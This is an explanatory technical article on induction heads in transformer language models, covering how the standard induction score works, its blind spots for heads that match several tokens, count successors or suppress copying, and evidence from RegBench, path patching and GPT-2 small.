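# Induction scores for heads that match several tokens, count successors or suppress copying

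## Induction heads and the standard induction score

An induction head is a part of a transformer language model that helps continue patterns from earlier in the input. If a text contains the name "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to the word that came after the first "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described these heads in small two-layer models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads might account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start. Interpretability researchers have used induction heads as a stock example ever since. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez,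 Wu and colleagues (2026), uses them as a case study in three places.

Researchers usually identify induction heads with a single score. They run the model on a random string of tokens repeated twice and measure how strongly each head, at each token in the second copy, attends to the token that followed it in the first. The test takes little compute and separates induction heads well from the many heads that do something else, but it doesn't distinguish well between different kinds of induction head. Several kinds can get close to a perfect score. Some attend only when two or three tokens in a row match, while the standard induction head needs only one. Others average everything that has followed the current token so far, so their output amounts to a small frequency table. Others attend to the same position as the standard head but make the token there less likely.

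### Inside an attention head

A language model works on tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. For each position in the input, the model holds a vector that starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into logits, one number for each entry in the vocabulary. The model assigns a higher probability of coming next to tokens with higher logits.

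Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its output to the residual stream. At each position (the query), a head distributes weights that sum to one over that position and all earlier positions (the keys). These weights are the head's attention pattern, and $A_{t,j}$ is the weight that a head at position $t$ places on position $j$.

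The QK circuit sets the attention pattern. One matrix turns the vector at position $t$ into a query vector, another turns the vector at each available position into a key vector, and the softmax function converts the dot products of the query with the keys into weights. The OV circuit sets what the head writes. It takes the vector $x_j$ at each position, passes it through two further matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

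$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

One can study these two circuits separately. Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In an attention-only model, ignoring a normalization step, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens. The position a head attends to therefore doesn't constrain what the head does with the token there, and it can copy the token, ignore it, or write its negative.

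### Two heads in a row

Suppose the input is A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens. An induction head at the second A has to attend to B because A came before it. A single head can't do this alone, because the dot product that determines its attention to B depends on the vectors at the second A and at B, and in the first layer the vector at B contains no information about the previous token. One-layer models therefore have no induction heads.

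A two-layer model solves this problem with two heads. At each position, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends to the position before and adds a copy of that token to the current position's residual stream. The vector at B then encodes both "B" and "preceded by A", in different subspaces. The induction head, in the later layer, builds its keys from the "preceded by" part and its query from the current token. At the second A, the query matches the key at B, so B gets most of the attention weight and the OV circuit raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues call this link K-composition, because the first head's output feeds into the second head's keys.

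They found this arrangement by analyzing a two-layer model. One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, with a little weight on the current token and the token two back, and several second-layer heads used its output in their keys. They then ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary patterns in language don't help. The second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. When the current token had not occurred before, these heads attended to the start marker at the beginning of the input and contributed little, which matters for the calculations below.

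Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more quantitative check in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group replaced the attention scores of each head in its own two-layer models with an idealized version, then measured how much of the increase in loss from deleting the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact A B … A matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens recovered another 10%. The exact-match rule is therefore an approximation even in these small models, partly because it ignores longer matches.

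The mechanism is harder to specify in larger models. Elhage and colleagues report that K-composition with a previous-token head remains the basic building block, but they say that the circuit can be more complicated and that induction heads can form in a second way in models that keep position information in the residual stream. In a later paper covering 34 models, the same group, writing as Olsson and colleagues, defines induction heads by two behaviors on a repeated random sequence instead of by their wiring. In prefix matching, a property of the QK circuit, the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. In copying, a property of the OV circuit, the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. A head must show both behaviors to qualify.

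### The standard score

The standard induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, measures only the prefix-matching half. Draw $s$ random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_s$ and write them out twice. Position $s+i$ then holds the same token as position $i$, and the token that followed it the first time stands at position $i+1$. Position $i+1$ is the induction target for the query at $s+i$. (In general, an induction target is any position whose preceding token or tokens match the most recent token or tokens at the query.) The score is the head's mean attention to the target:

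$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

The sum stops at $s-1$ because the token after the first $r_s$ is the start of the second copy, so the prompt only needs to contain $r_1 \dots r_s\, r_1 \dots r_{s-1}$. Most people feed in both copies whole, which doesn't change the score because no position can attend to a later one.

Olsson and colleagues chose random token sequences to rule out heads that attend to tokens just because they are generally plausible. In real text, a head might attend to "Dursley" after "Mrs" because names often follow titles, regardless of what came after the earlier "Mrs".

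In the nine-token prompt *lamp river seven cold under lamp river seven cold*, the score averages four of a head's attention weights. The token at position 6 is *lamp*, which was followed by *river* at position 2 the first time, so the first weight is from position 6 to position 2. The others are from 7 to 3, from 8 to 4 and from 9 to 5. If these weights are 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.75, the head's score is 3.40 / 4 = 0.85.

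Moving the key by one position gives a different measurement. The weight from position 6 to position 1 measures attention from *lamp* to the earlier *lamp*, which is duplicate-token attention and not evidence of induction. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how language models cope with corrupted input, computes the induction and duplicate-token scores from the same repeated prompt.

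The formula has hardly changed over the years. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, apply it exactly as above, with $s = 50$, a start marker in front, and an average over 40 random sequences. They use it to pick out the induction heads of three language models that they connected to a speech encoder. In the Llama version, blocking the ten top-scoring heads from attending to the speech roughly doubled the word error rate, from about 3.5% to between 7.1% and 8.3%, while blocking ten random heads from the same layers changed nothing, so the score does find heads that the model relies on. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, make a trivial change to the formula, keeping the last token of the second copy and dividing by $s$.

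A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014 at $s = 50$. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses 50 tokens, labels every head above 0.3 an induction head and no head below 0.1, and decides the cases in between by looking for the bend in the curve of sorted scores. These cut-offs are lenient, since a head can put two thirds of its attention elsewhere and still count as an induction head.

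### The copying score, and a slip in the definition

Olsson and colleagues measured copying separately. They gave the model 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and passed the head's output directly through the unembedding to get its effect on the logits. They then subtracted the mean from these logits and set negative values to zero. The copying score is the amount by which the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, divided by the total amount by which it raises the logits of all the tokens in the sample. By their account, this ratio runs from 0, when the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended token's, and they rescaled it to run from -1 to 1. They averaged over ten samples.

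As the paper describes this procedure, the 25 tokens do not repeat, so an induction head has no target to attend to, and the score reflects what the OV circuit does with whatever tokens receive attention by default. The sequences also lack a start marker, which was left out by mistake. According to the paper, some heads that match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores on test sequences without this marker. The step that discards negative values matters more for telling heads apart. A head that strongly lowers the logit of the attended token gets a ratio of 0, as does a head that leaves that token alone and raises an unrelated one, so both score -1. The score therefore identifies heads that copy, but it does not measure how strongly the other heads lower the attended token's logit.

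Their prefix-matching measurement also used 25 random tokens, this time in four copies after a start marker. Their description of it contains a slip. They write that it averages the attention from a token back to "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Read literally, that is position $i-1$, the token just before the earlier occurrence, whereas the standard formula uses $i+1$, the token just after it.

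The paper's formal definition has the same problem. It describes a head that attends to earlier tokens which "were followed by" the current one, then says that this is the token induction would suggest comes next. In A B … A, the token followed by A is whatever came before A, but induction suggests B. The change log shows that the original text said "preceded by the current token", which correctly describes B. In September 2022 the group marked that phrase as an error and reversed it.

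The rest of the paper, including the worked examples and the account of the circuit, fits $i+1$, so this is almost certainly a mistake only in the prose. Later users have corrected it without comment. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, follow the four-copy procedure and specify the token immediately after the earlier occurrence. On the literal reading, an ideal induction head would score 0, and a high score would go to a head that attends to the token immediately before the earlier occurrence, which is not induction.

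### What a high score leaves open

A head's order, $k$, is the number of recent tokens it matches, counting the current one. An ordinary induction head has order 1. At the end of X A B … X A, a head of order 2 attends to B because both X and A match. If the sequence ended in Y A instead, the head would not attend to B. Olsson and colleagues noted in a footnote that they often saw heads that loosely matched several preceding tokens.

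Consider an ideal head of order $k$. When its $k$ most recent tokens have occurred before in the same order, it puts all its weight on the token that came next. When they haven't, it rests on the first position. Suppose also that the $s$ random tokens are all different. At position $s+i$ in the second copy, the $k$ most recent tokens are $r_{i-k+1}, \dots, r_i$, as long as $i$ is at least $k$. That run occurred in the first copy, so the head finds its target. If $i$ is smaller than $k$, the run reaches back across the join between the copies and contains $r_s$ followed by $r_1$. This pair has not occurred before, so there is no match. The head therefore misses for the first $k-1$ values of $i$ and hits for the remaining $s-k$. The misses add nothing, since position 1 is never a target, and the score comes to

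$$\frac{s-k}{s-1}$$

With the five tokens from before, the order of a head is easy to see:

| Query | Target | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, *lamp* | 2, *river* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, *river* | 3, *seven* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, *seven* | 4, *cold* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9, *cold* | 5, *under* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

At position 6 the two most recent tokens are *under lamp*. The first *lamp* had no token before it, so the head of order 2 finds no match there. At position 7 the two most recent tokens are *lamp river*, which occurred earlier, and from then on the head behaves exactly like a head of order 1.

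In practice, the test uses sequences longer than five tokens. At $s = 50$ the three scores are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.96. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 tokens, which brings them to 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998. Only the first few positions after the join provide evidence about order, so averaging over a longer sequence dilutes it. Extra copies weaken this evidence further, because from the third copy onwards the pair *under lamp* has an earlier occurrence too.

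Real heads are also far from ideal. A head of order 1 that puts 96% of its attention on the target scores the same as an ideal head of order 3. Since people accept heads with scores of 0.3 as induction heads, a difference of 0.02 is too small to tell heads of different orders apart. A head might also favor long matches but fall back on a single-token match when there is nothing longer. Such a head can score 1, however long the matches it favors.

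Assuming that the tokens all differ introduces little error. Only about one in forty sequences of 50 tokens drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary contains a repeated token, and Pouw and colleagues avoid repeats entirely by drawing without replacement. Because repeats are rare or absent, these sequences don't reveal the second difference between heads, which concerns tokens with more than one earlier occurrence.

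In ordinary text, the current token has often appeared several times before, with different successors. In the sequence A B … A C … A B … A, a head that attends only to the latest induction target copies B. A statistical induction head spreads its attention evenly over all the targets, so its output gives the frequencies of what came next, two thirds B and one third C. On the standard prompt, every token in the second copy has exactly one earlier occurrence and therefore one target, so both heads attend to the same position and score 1. Their scores are exactly equal, unlike the result for order, where a more careful measurement might pick up a small difference.

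Saanum (2025) shows that real heads differ in how they attend to earlier repetitions. He gave the model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and looked at the induction heads in layer 15. One preferred the most recent repetition, another preferred the first, and a third divided its attention roughly equally among all of them. With two copies, all three heads would have had only one earlier repetition to attend to. Even the seven-copy prompt does not show whether a head tracks how often different successors occur, because a given word in a repeated phrase is mostly followed by the same word every time. For the same reason, a head that counts successors still scores 1 if one adds up its attention weights on all the targets in a four-copy prompt.

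The standard induction score doesn't measure the sign of a head's output. It is computed only from attention weights, so the OV circuit doesn't affect it. If a head has a score of 0.95 and we reverse the sign of every entry in $W_O$, the score is still 0.95, because the head's attention pattern depends only on its query and key matrices and the residual stream that enters its layer. But the head now lowers every logit that it used to raise. A head that attends to the induction target and makes the token there less probable is called a suppressing induction head, and the standard score doesn't distinguish it from an ordinary induction head.

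The copying score is meant to test whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to, but many papers leave it out. Olsson and colleagues found that the two scores tend to go together. A head that scores above zero on prefix matching is more often above zero on copying too, and the link is tightest among the strongest prefix matchers. Aoyama and colleagues computed a version of both scores, found them highly correlated, and reported mainly the attention score. Pouw and colleagues grant that one should in principle demonstrate both properties, but rely on the attention score as a "behavioral proxy". This is probably fine for questions about induction heads as a group, such as when they appear during training. But the attention score can't show whether an individual head copies, because suppressing heads are exceptions to the correlation. Fedorchenko and Alumäe define an induction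 head by prefix matching and copying together but select on prefix matching alone, so a head that lowered the logit of the right token would rank as high on their list as one that raised it.

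## Heads that match several preceding tokens

An n-gram induction head is an induction head of order 2 or more. It behaves differently from an ordinary induction head when the current token has had more than one successor. In the sequence A B C … X B D … A B, a head of order 1 has two induction targets, C and D, since each comes right after a B. A head of order 2 has only C, because the B before D follows X rather than A.

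Longer matches help most when the current token is a common one. Suppose an article has mentioned the Bank of England and the University of Oxford, and has now reached "Bank of" again. Both "England" and "Oxford" have followed "of", so matching "of" alone doesn't favor "England" over "Oxford", but matching "Bank of" does. However, pairs and triples repeat less often than single tokens, so a head that needs a long match will often find none.

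Papers count the length of the match differently. A 3-gram model predicts a token from the two before it, so it corresponds to order 2. In work on Markov chains (random sequences in which the next token depends only on the last few), a "conditional 3-gram" uses three earlier tokens, so it corresponds to order 3. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) also mentions the name "long-prefix induction head" for heads of higher order.

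### What the head has to compare

Write $x_n$ for the token at position $n$. Position $j$ is an induction target of order $k$ for the query at $t$ if

$$x_{j-1} = x_t,\quad x_{j-2} = x_{t-1},\quad \dots,\quad x_{j-k} = x_{t-k+1}$$

Rajaraman and colleagues define a head of order $k$ as one whose attention peaks at exactly these positions. At $k = 1$ this is the ordinary circuit, where only the key needs an extra token. At $k = 2$ the earlier layers have to supply the key with the two tokens before it, and the query with the one token before it in addition to its own.

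Suppose each position stores $k+1$ tokens, its own and the $k$ before it, in separate subspaces of the residual stream. A head can then compare the query's own token with the token one before the key, the query's previous token with the token two before the key, and so on. If each match adds one to the attention score, a key that matches on all $k$ tokens scores $k$, and a key that matches on all but one scores $k-1$. Multiplying the scores by 5 before the softmax gives the full match about 148 times the weight of the partial one. With a smaller multiplier, partial matches keep a significant share of the attention, as *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows.

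### Getting the context into place

A model can store the extra tokens by running previous-token heads in series. The first head copies $x_{n-1}$ to position $n$, as in the ordinary circuit. By the next layer, position $n-1$ holds both $x_{n-1}$ and $x_{n-2}$, so a second previous-token head can copy both to position $n$. A head in a later layer can then match two tokens. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found what looks like this arrangement in a model they trained, with copying in layers 2 and 3 and matching in layer 5.

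Each further head of this kind adds one token, so order $k$ takes $k$ copying layers and one matching layer. Looking further back takes fewer layers. If the second head attends two positions back instead of one, it fetches $x_{n-2}$ and $x_{n-3}$ together, and position $n$ then covers four tokens. A third head that looks four positions back brings the total to eight. Rajaraman and colleagues use this doubling in a construction whose depth grows only logarithmically with $k$. They give the number of layers as $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$, but this seems to leave out the matching layer. The formula gives one layer at $k = 1$, though even an ordinary induction head needs two, and three layers at $k = 7$, which a lower bound in the same paper rules out; adding one layer corrects both cases.

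The copying heads can also be in the same layer. With $k$ heads in the first layer, the first attends one position back, the second two back, and so on, and a single head in the second layer does the matching. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, describe such a model for a more general task, in which each token depends on $k$ earlier tokens, not necessarily the most recent ones. They also trained transformers on this task, and in three examples, two with $k = 2$ and one with $k = 3$, each first-layer head learned to attend to a different one of the $k$ positions.

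Their construction uses a shortcut that a language model couldn't use. The task asks for a prediction only at the end of the sequence, so the first-layer heads at the last position can fetch what the query needs instead of what a key needs. A language model predicts at every position, so each position serves both as a query and as a key for later positions. The version by Rajaraman and colleagues allows both roles because every position keeps its own token alongside the $k$ copied ones.

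All of these circuits need more heads or more layers as the order rises. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in attention-only models if the heads before the last layer attend by position alone. If layer $\ell$ has $h_\ell$ heads, the last layer can't contain a head of order $k$ when the product of $h_\ell + 1$ over all earlier layers is at most $k-2$. With one head per layer, a two-layer model therefore can't reach order 4, and a three-layer model can't reach order 6.

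Yet standard transformers do better than that in practice. When the same group trained models with one head per layer for long enough, two-layer models learned Markov chains up to order 4 and three-layer models learned order 8, the highest order the group tried. Unlike attention-only models, standard transformers have MLPs, which are small feed-forward networks that act on each position separately, and layer normalization, which rescales the vectors. With these, Rajaraman and colleagues constructed a head of any order from three layers with one head each.

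### Two layers for any order

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote et al., 2025) reduced this to two layers, again with one head each. Like the three-layer construction, its circuit stores the earlier tokens in one weighted sum, whereas the attention-only circuits give each token its own subspace.

The first-layer head at position $n$ attends to the $k$ previous positions with weights in the ratio $3 : 9 : \dots : 3^k$, so the oldest token gets the most. Let $e_x$ be the vector with a 1 in the place for token $x$ and zeros elsewhere. Up to scaling, the head writes

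$$V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i\, e_{x_{n-i}}$$

The sum preserves the order of the tokens. An entry of 12 for a token can only be $3 + 9$, which means that the token appears both one and two positions back.

$V_n$ is what the key needs. The query needs the same kind of sum over a window one position later, which includes the current token and leaves out the oldest one:

$$U_n = V_n - 3^k e_{x_{n-k}} + e_{x_n}$$

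A second head in the first layer could compute $U_n$ directly, and Ekbote and colleagues give that version as a warm-up. In the one-head version, the MLP computes $U_n$ from $V_n$ by subtracting the oldest token and adding the current one. The oldest token's entry in $V_n$ is at least $3^k$, while any other token's entry is at most $3 + 9 + \dots + 3^{k-1}$, which is less than half of $3^k$, so the MLP can identify the oldest token with a threshold between these values.

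Layer normalization then scales both vectors to length 1, and the second-layer head uses their dot product as its attention score. The score is 1 if the $k$ tokens before the key match the $k$ most recent tokens at the query, and less than 1 otherwise. If the head multiplies the scores by a large enough constant, it spreads nearly all its attention evenly over the keys where all $k$ tokens match.

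In this example of the order-2 circuit, the sequence is A B C … A B, and letters stand for the vectors $e_x$. At C, the previous token is B and the one before it is A, so $V = 3B + 9A$. If the token before the last A is Y, then $V = 3A + 9Y$ at the final B. The MLP removes $9Y$ and adds $B$ to get $U = B + 3A$. $U$ points in the same direction as $3B + 9A$, so the head attends to C.

Partial matches are ranked oddly because the older token has three times the weight of the current one. If the sequence also contains X B D, the score for D is only 0.1, although the current token matches. If it contains A Z E, the score for E is 0.9, although the current token doesn't match. At order 4, a position that matches on everything except the current token scores 0.9988. To give a full match ten times the weight of that position, the head has to multiply its scores by about 1,900. With separate subspaces,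 a multiplier of 2.3 gives the same ratio at any order. The theorem therefore establishes that two layers are enough in principle, but the circuit it describes needs very large weights at high orders.

Some evidence suggests that training finds something similar. Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer, one-head transformer on random Markov chains of order 3. In their attention maps, the first-layer head attends to the three previous positions, most strongly to the oldest, and to nothing further back, as in the construction. The second-layer map looks close to the ideal one. Their proof that gradient descent finds an induction head covers only order 1, in a simplified model where the MLP is assumed to be already correct.

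*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) gives a rough idea of how models come to use a longer context during training. Its attention-only models, with three heads in each layer, had to learn to predict the next token from the last two. They first predicted from overall token frequencies, then from the last token alone, and finally from both of the last two, with long plateaus between these stages.

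The circuits compare as follows:

| How the earlier layers supply the context | Order 2 | Order 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in series, each looking one back | 3 layers | 8 layers |
| Heads in series, doubling the distance | 3 layers | 4 layers |
| Heads side by side | 2 layers, 2 heads in the first | 2 layers, 7 heads in the first |
| Weighted sum, Rajaraman and colleagues | 3 layers | 3 layers |
| Weighted sum, Ekbote and colleagues | 2 layers | 2 layers |

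Large language models have enough layers and heads for any of these, and could mix them, which makes it hard to recognize an n-gram induction head by its wiring. Finding two previous-token heads in series would suggest a head of order 2 in a later layer, but not finding them would be weak evidence against one, so it's safer to identify these heads by what they attend to.

### Random automata

The best-known example of such a head comes from Akyürek and colleagues, who called it an n-gram head. They wanted a test of in-context learning that was harder than copying but still simple enough to analyze, so they built RegBench, a benchmark based on random automata. Each automaton has 4 to 12 states, plus a starting state. At most four arrows lead out of each state to other states, and each arrow carries a symbol. To generate a string, one begins at the starting state, follows a random arrow, writes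 down its symbol and repeats from the new state. A problem consists of 10 to 20 strings from the same automaton, about 382 symbols in total. The test problems use new automata, so a model has to work out from the earlier strings which symbols can come next.

A perfect solution would reconstruct the automaton and track its current state. Looking up what followed the last symbol or two earlier in the prompt takes less computation. Two symbols are usually a better guide than one, since arrows with the same symbol can lead to different states. Transformers did this task much better than the nine other architectures in the comparison, and no architecture did well with a single layer.

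The group then looked at the attention maps of an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, which they had trained on 2,500 problems. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attend to the previous token. The head in layer 5 attends to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. When the input ends in *n h*, for example, it attends to every symbol that came right after an earlier *n h*. It doesn't attend more to symbols that the automaton produced from the same state, which one might expect it to do if the model had reconstructed the automaton.

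This description of a head of order 2 is convincing, but it rests on looking at pictures, and the map in the paper covers only about thirty positions of one example sequence. Akyürek and colleagues didn't define a numerical score for n-gram heads, so there is no measurement of how much of the head's attention goes to full matches and how much to positions where only the last symbol matches. They also didn't report removing the head to see whether the predictions got worse.

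The standard induction score might have helped here. RegBench has only 18 symbols, so a random sequence of 50 contains most of them several times. An ideal head of order 1 that spreads its attention over all its targets would score roughly 0.3 on the repeated sequence, because most of its attention would go to the wrong occurrences. A head of order 2 would score roughly 0.9. The score doesn't distinguish the two in language models, where random tokens hardly ever repeat.

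### Probes and predictions

The paper's other evidence concerns the model as a whole. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small networks that estimate a quantity from a model's internal vectors. Given the vector at one position and a candidate next symbol, a probe estimated how often that symbol had followed the most recent symbols earlier in the prompt. Probes on transformers had much lower errors than probes on the other architectures for frequencies after one or two symbols, but there was no clear difference for raw counts.

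One would expect that pattern from attention. A head's weights sum to one, so a head that spreads them over all its targets produces proportions, and an output of "two thirds C" looks the same after three occurrences as after thirty. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the layer-5 head put it there or that later layers use it. Probes also detected whether two positions shared the same automaton state more accurately in transformers than in other architectures, so the vectors may contain more than short-range frequencies.

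The group also compared the transformers' predictions with those of simpler models. They used total variation distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common, and averaged it over the first 100 symbols of the test problems. The comparison included 2-gram and 3-gram models that count within the prompt. It also included a small network, the "learned reweighting", whose only inputs are the frequencies of symbols overall, after the last symbol and after the last two. The published version gives all the pairwise distances:

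| Transformer | 2-gram (order 1) | 3-gram (order 2) | Learned reweighting | True language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 8 layers | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 4 layers | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 2 layers | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The distances that the paper discusses in its text, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.36, are for the 12-layer model, not the 8-layer model with the n-gram head, but this makes almost no difference. The deeper models are closer to the 3-gram model and the shallower ones to the 2-gram model, which fits the idea that only the deeper ones match two symbols. However, the gaps are small, and the two n-gram models are only 0.12 apart.

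The learned reweighting is the more impressive result. Transformers that differ only in their random starting weights are 0.11 apart on average, so 0.16 is close for a network whose only information about the prompt is frequencies. The result also suggests that the transformer combines several orders rather than relying only on a head of order 2.

The distance of 0.36 to the true language is less informative than it seems, because the true probabilities depend on the automaton's current state, which a model often can't determine from a short prompt. The 3-gram model is about as far off, at 0.38. A fairer comparison is with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates the automaton from the prompt alone. Its predictions are 0.31 away from the 12-layer transformer's, so the transformer does behave more like a model that counts n-grams than one that reconstructs the automaton.

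### The formula for the ideal pattern

Akyürek and colleagues also wrote down the attention pattern of an ideal n-gram head. With $t$ for the query and $j$ for the key, it reads

$$A(n)_{t,j} \propto \mathbf{1}\Big[\Big(\bigwedge_{m=1}^{n} x_{t-m} = x_{j-m-1}\Big) \wedge (t > j)\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if all $n$ comparisons hold and the key is earlier than the query, and 0 otherwise. The index is wrong because $m$ starts at 1, which leaves out the current token, $x_t$. With $n = 1$, the formula should give an ordinary induction head. But on A B C … A Z E … A B, the printed formula gives C and E equal weight because each is two positions after an A, and the current token, B, has no effect. The version published at ICML has the same mistake.

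If $m$ runs from 0 to $n-1$, the formula gives the behavior that the paper describes, and $n$ is the order. The definitions of Rajaraman and colleagues and Ekbote and colleagues agree with this corrected formula, and so does the code in the paper's appendix. The code compares the current token with all earlier tokens, adds a comparison one step further back for each higher order, and then moves the matches forward by one position so that the head attends to the successors. So the mistake doesn't affect the experiments, but a score based on the printed formula would measure the wrong thing.

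The ideal head gives equal weight to every target, which makes it a statistical induction head as well as an n-gram one. The two properties are independent, since a head could match two tokens and attend only to the latest match. The code also lets the head output nothing when there is no match, which a learned head can't do because its attention weights have to sum to one.

### Hard-wired n-gram heads

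Akyürek and colleagues then built this pattern into models. The formula fixes where these heads attend, and training adjusts only what they do with the vectors they fetch. On RegBench, they added the heads to RetNet and GLA, two architectures that compress the past into a fixed-size memory. RetNet's accuracy, the share of its top predictions that the automaton allows, rose from 80.0% to 81.4% with a head of order 1. Adding a head of order 2 raised it to 92.5%, about level with the transformer's 92.6%, and order 3 raised it to 94%. GLA gained most from the head of order 1, which raised its accuracy from 52.6% to 81.9%, and order 2 raised it to 92.9%.

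Next they tried ordinary text, with models of 340 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens. They replaced two layers of each model with sets of hard-wired heads of orders 1, 2 and 3, keeping the number of parameters the same. They measured perplexity, which is effectively the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It fell by 6.7% in the transformer, from 16.96 to 15.82, by 4.2% in RetNet and by 2.6% in GLA.

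Only GLA has a control that shows how much of this comes from matching more than one token. Hard-wired heads of order 1 alone lowered its perplexity by 0.11, compared with 0.41 for the mixture of orders, so most of GLA's gain depends on the longer matches. The transformer has no such control, so heads of order 1 could account for much of the 6.7%.

The transformer result is also evidence against the idea that n-gram induction heads are common. A transformer can learn these heads by itself, and if it had already learned good ones, hard-wired copies should have added little. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that current models are not good at learning them from text, particularly at this size. They infer this from the perplexity of small models trained fairly briefly, and measuring the heads of pretrained language models directly is a better test.

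## How far back induction heads in pretrained language models match

Some induction heads in models trained on ordinary text match more than one token. The clearest example is a head in GPT-2 small that puts very little attention on an induction target unless at least two tokens match. Measurements on a two-layer model, several Qwen models and Mistral-7B suggest the same, though less clearly. It's less clear how far beyond two tokens the matching extends, and some heads attend to certain earlier occurrences of a word more than others in ways that match length can't explain.

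### Small models

The early evidence comes from path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced in a study of GPT-2 small. Researchers run the model on one text but feed an unrelated text into every path through the network that they believe is unimportant. If they are right, the predictions hardly change. Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing, which can test more detailed claims of the same kind.

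Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, used path patching on the two induction heads of an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads, trained on web pages. They scored each explanation of these heads by its effect on the loss at individual tokens. A score of 100% means the loss stays the same at every token, and 0% means the explanation does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter.

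The textbook explanation scored 28.2%. It assumes that the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the previous-token head's output, and the value only on the token at the key position. Part of the shortfall was unrelated to match length. Several other first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they pass on an altered copy of the token there, and the induction heads seem to use it. Adding those routes to the explanation raised the score to 48.6%.

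The group then let the key depend on the three tokens before it, and the query on the current token and the two before that, which is the information a head of order 3 needs. The score rose to 55.2%, and three tokens was the shortest window that performed well. One first-layer head attends to several recent tokens and may supply the extra context. The result roughly fits Scherlis's finding that adding two-token matches to an idealized induction head recovered another 10% of the loss.

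However, path patching shows only where a head's information comes from. The extra tokens might let the heads match longer runs, or they might help in some other way, for example by marking words that are worth copying. One of the two heads also attends partly to earlier tokens that tend to recur in general, whatever came before them. Allowing for this, which has nothing to do with matching, raised the score by another 18.3 points, to 73.5%, a larger gain than the extra tokens gave.

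Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, also studied a two-layer attention-only model, and their definition of induction includes longer matches. An induction pattern is any run of $N$ tokens that occurs twice in a text, where the first $N-1$ tokens of the second occurrence predict the last one. Such a pattern provides a target of order $N-1$, and $N = 2$ is ordinary induction.

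To see which patterns each head helps with, they replaced the head's output with its average and searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. For an induction head, a token counted as part of an induction pattern if the head had attended most to an earlier copy of it. They classified two second-layer heads, 1:6 and 1:7, as induction heads. But this check uses only the attended token and the token that comes next, so it can't distinguish a one-token match from a five-token match. The definition allows higher-order heads, but the classification doesn't show whether the model has any.

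The study suggests that a model may also have several induction heads because they handle different kinds of text. The refined local learning coefficient estimates how much information it takes to specify a head's weights well enough to keep the loss low on a chosen kind of data. At the end of training, the two heads had nearly identical values on the full training set. On code, head 1:6 had a clearly higher value, and the tokens whose predictions worsened most when it was removed involved more punctuation and special characters.

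Longer matches also help in masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), matching the tokens two places away from the hidden one, in addition to its immediate neighbors, nearly doubled the strength of induction because the heads attended more sharply to the correct source. The paper puts the effective window at five tokens, including the hidden one.

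### Two heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) asked why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same job. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The group found that 5.1 mostly needs a match of at least two tokens, which they call a long prefix, while 5.5 needs only one.

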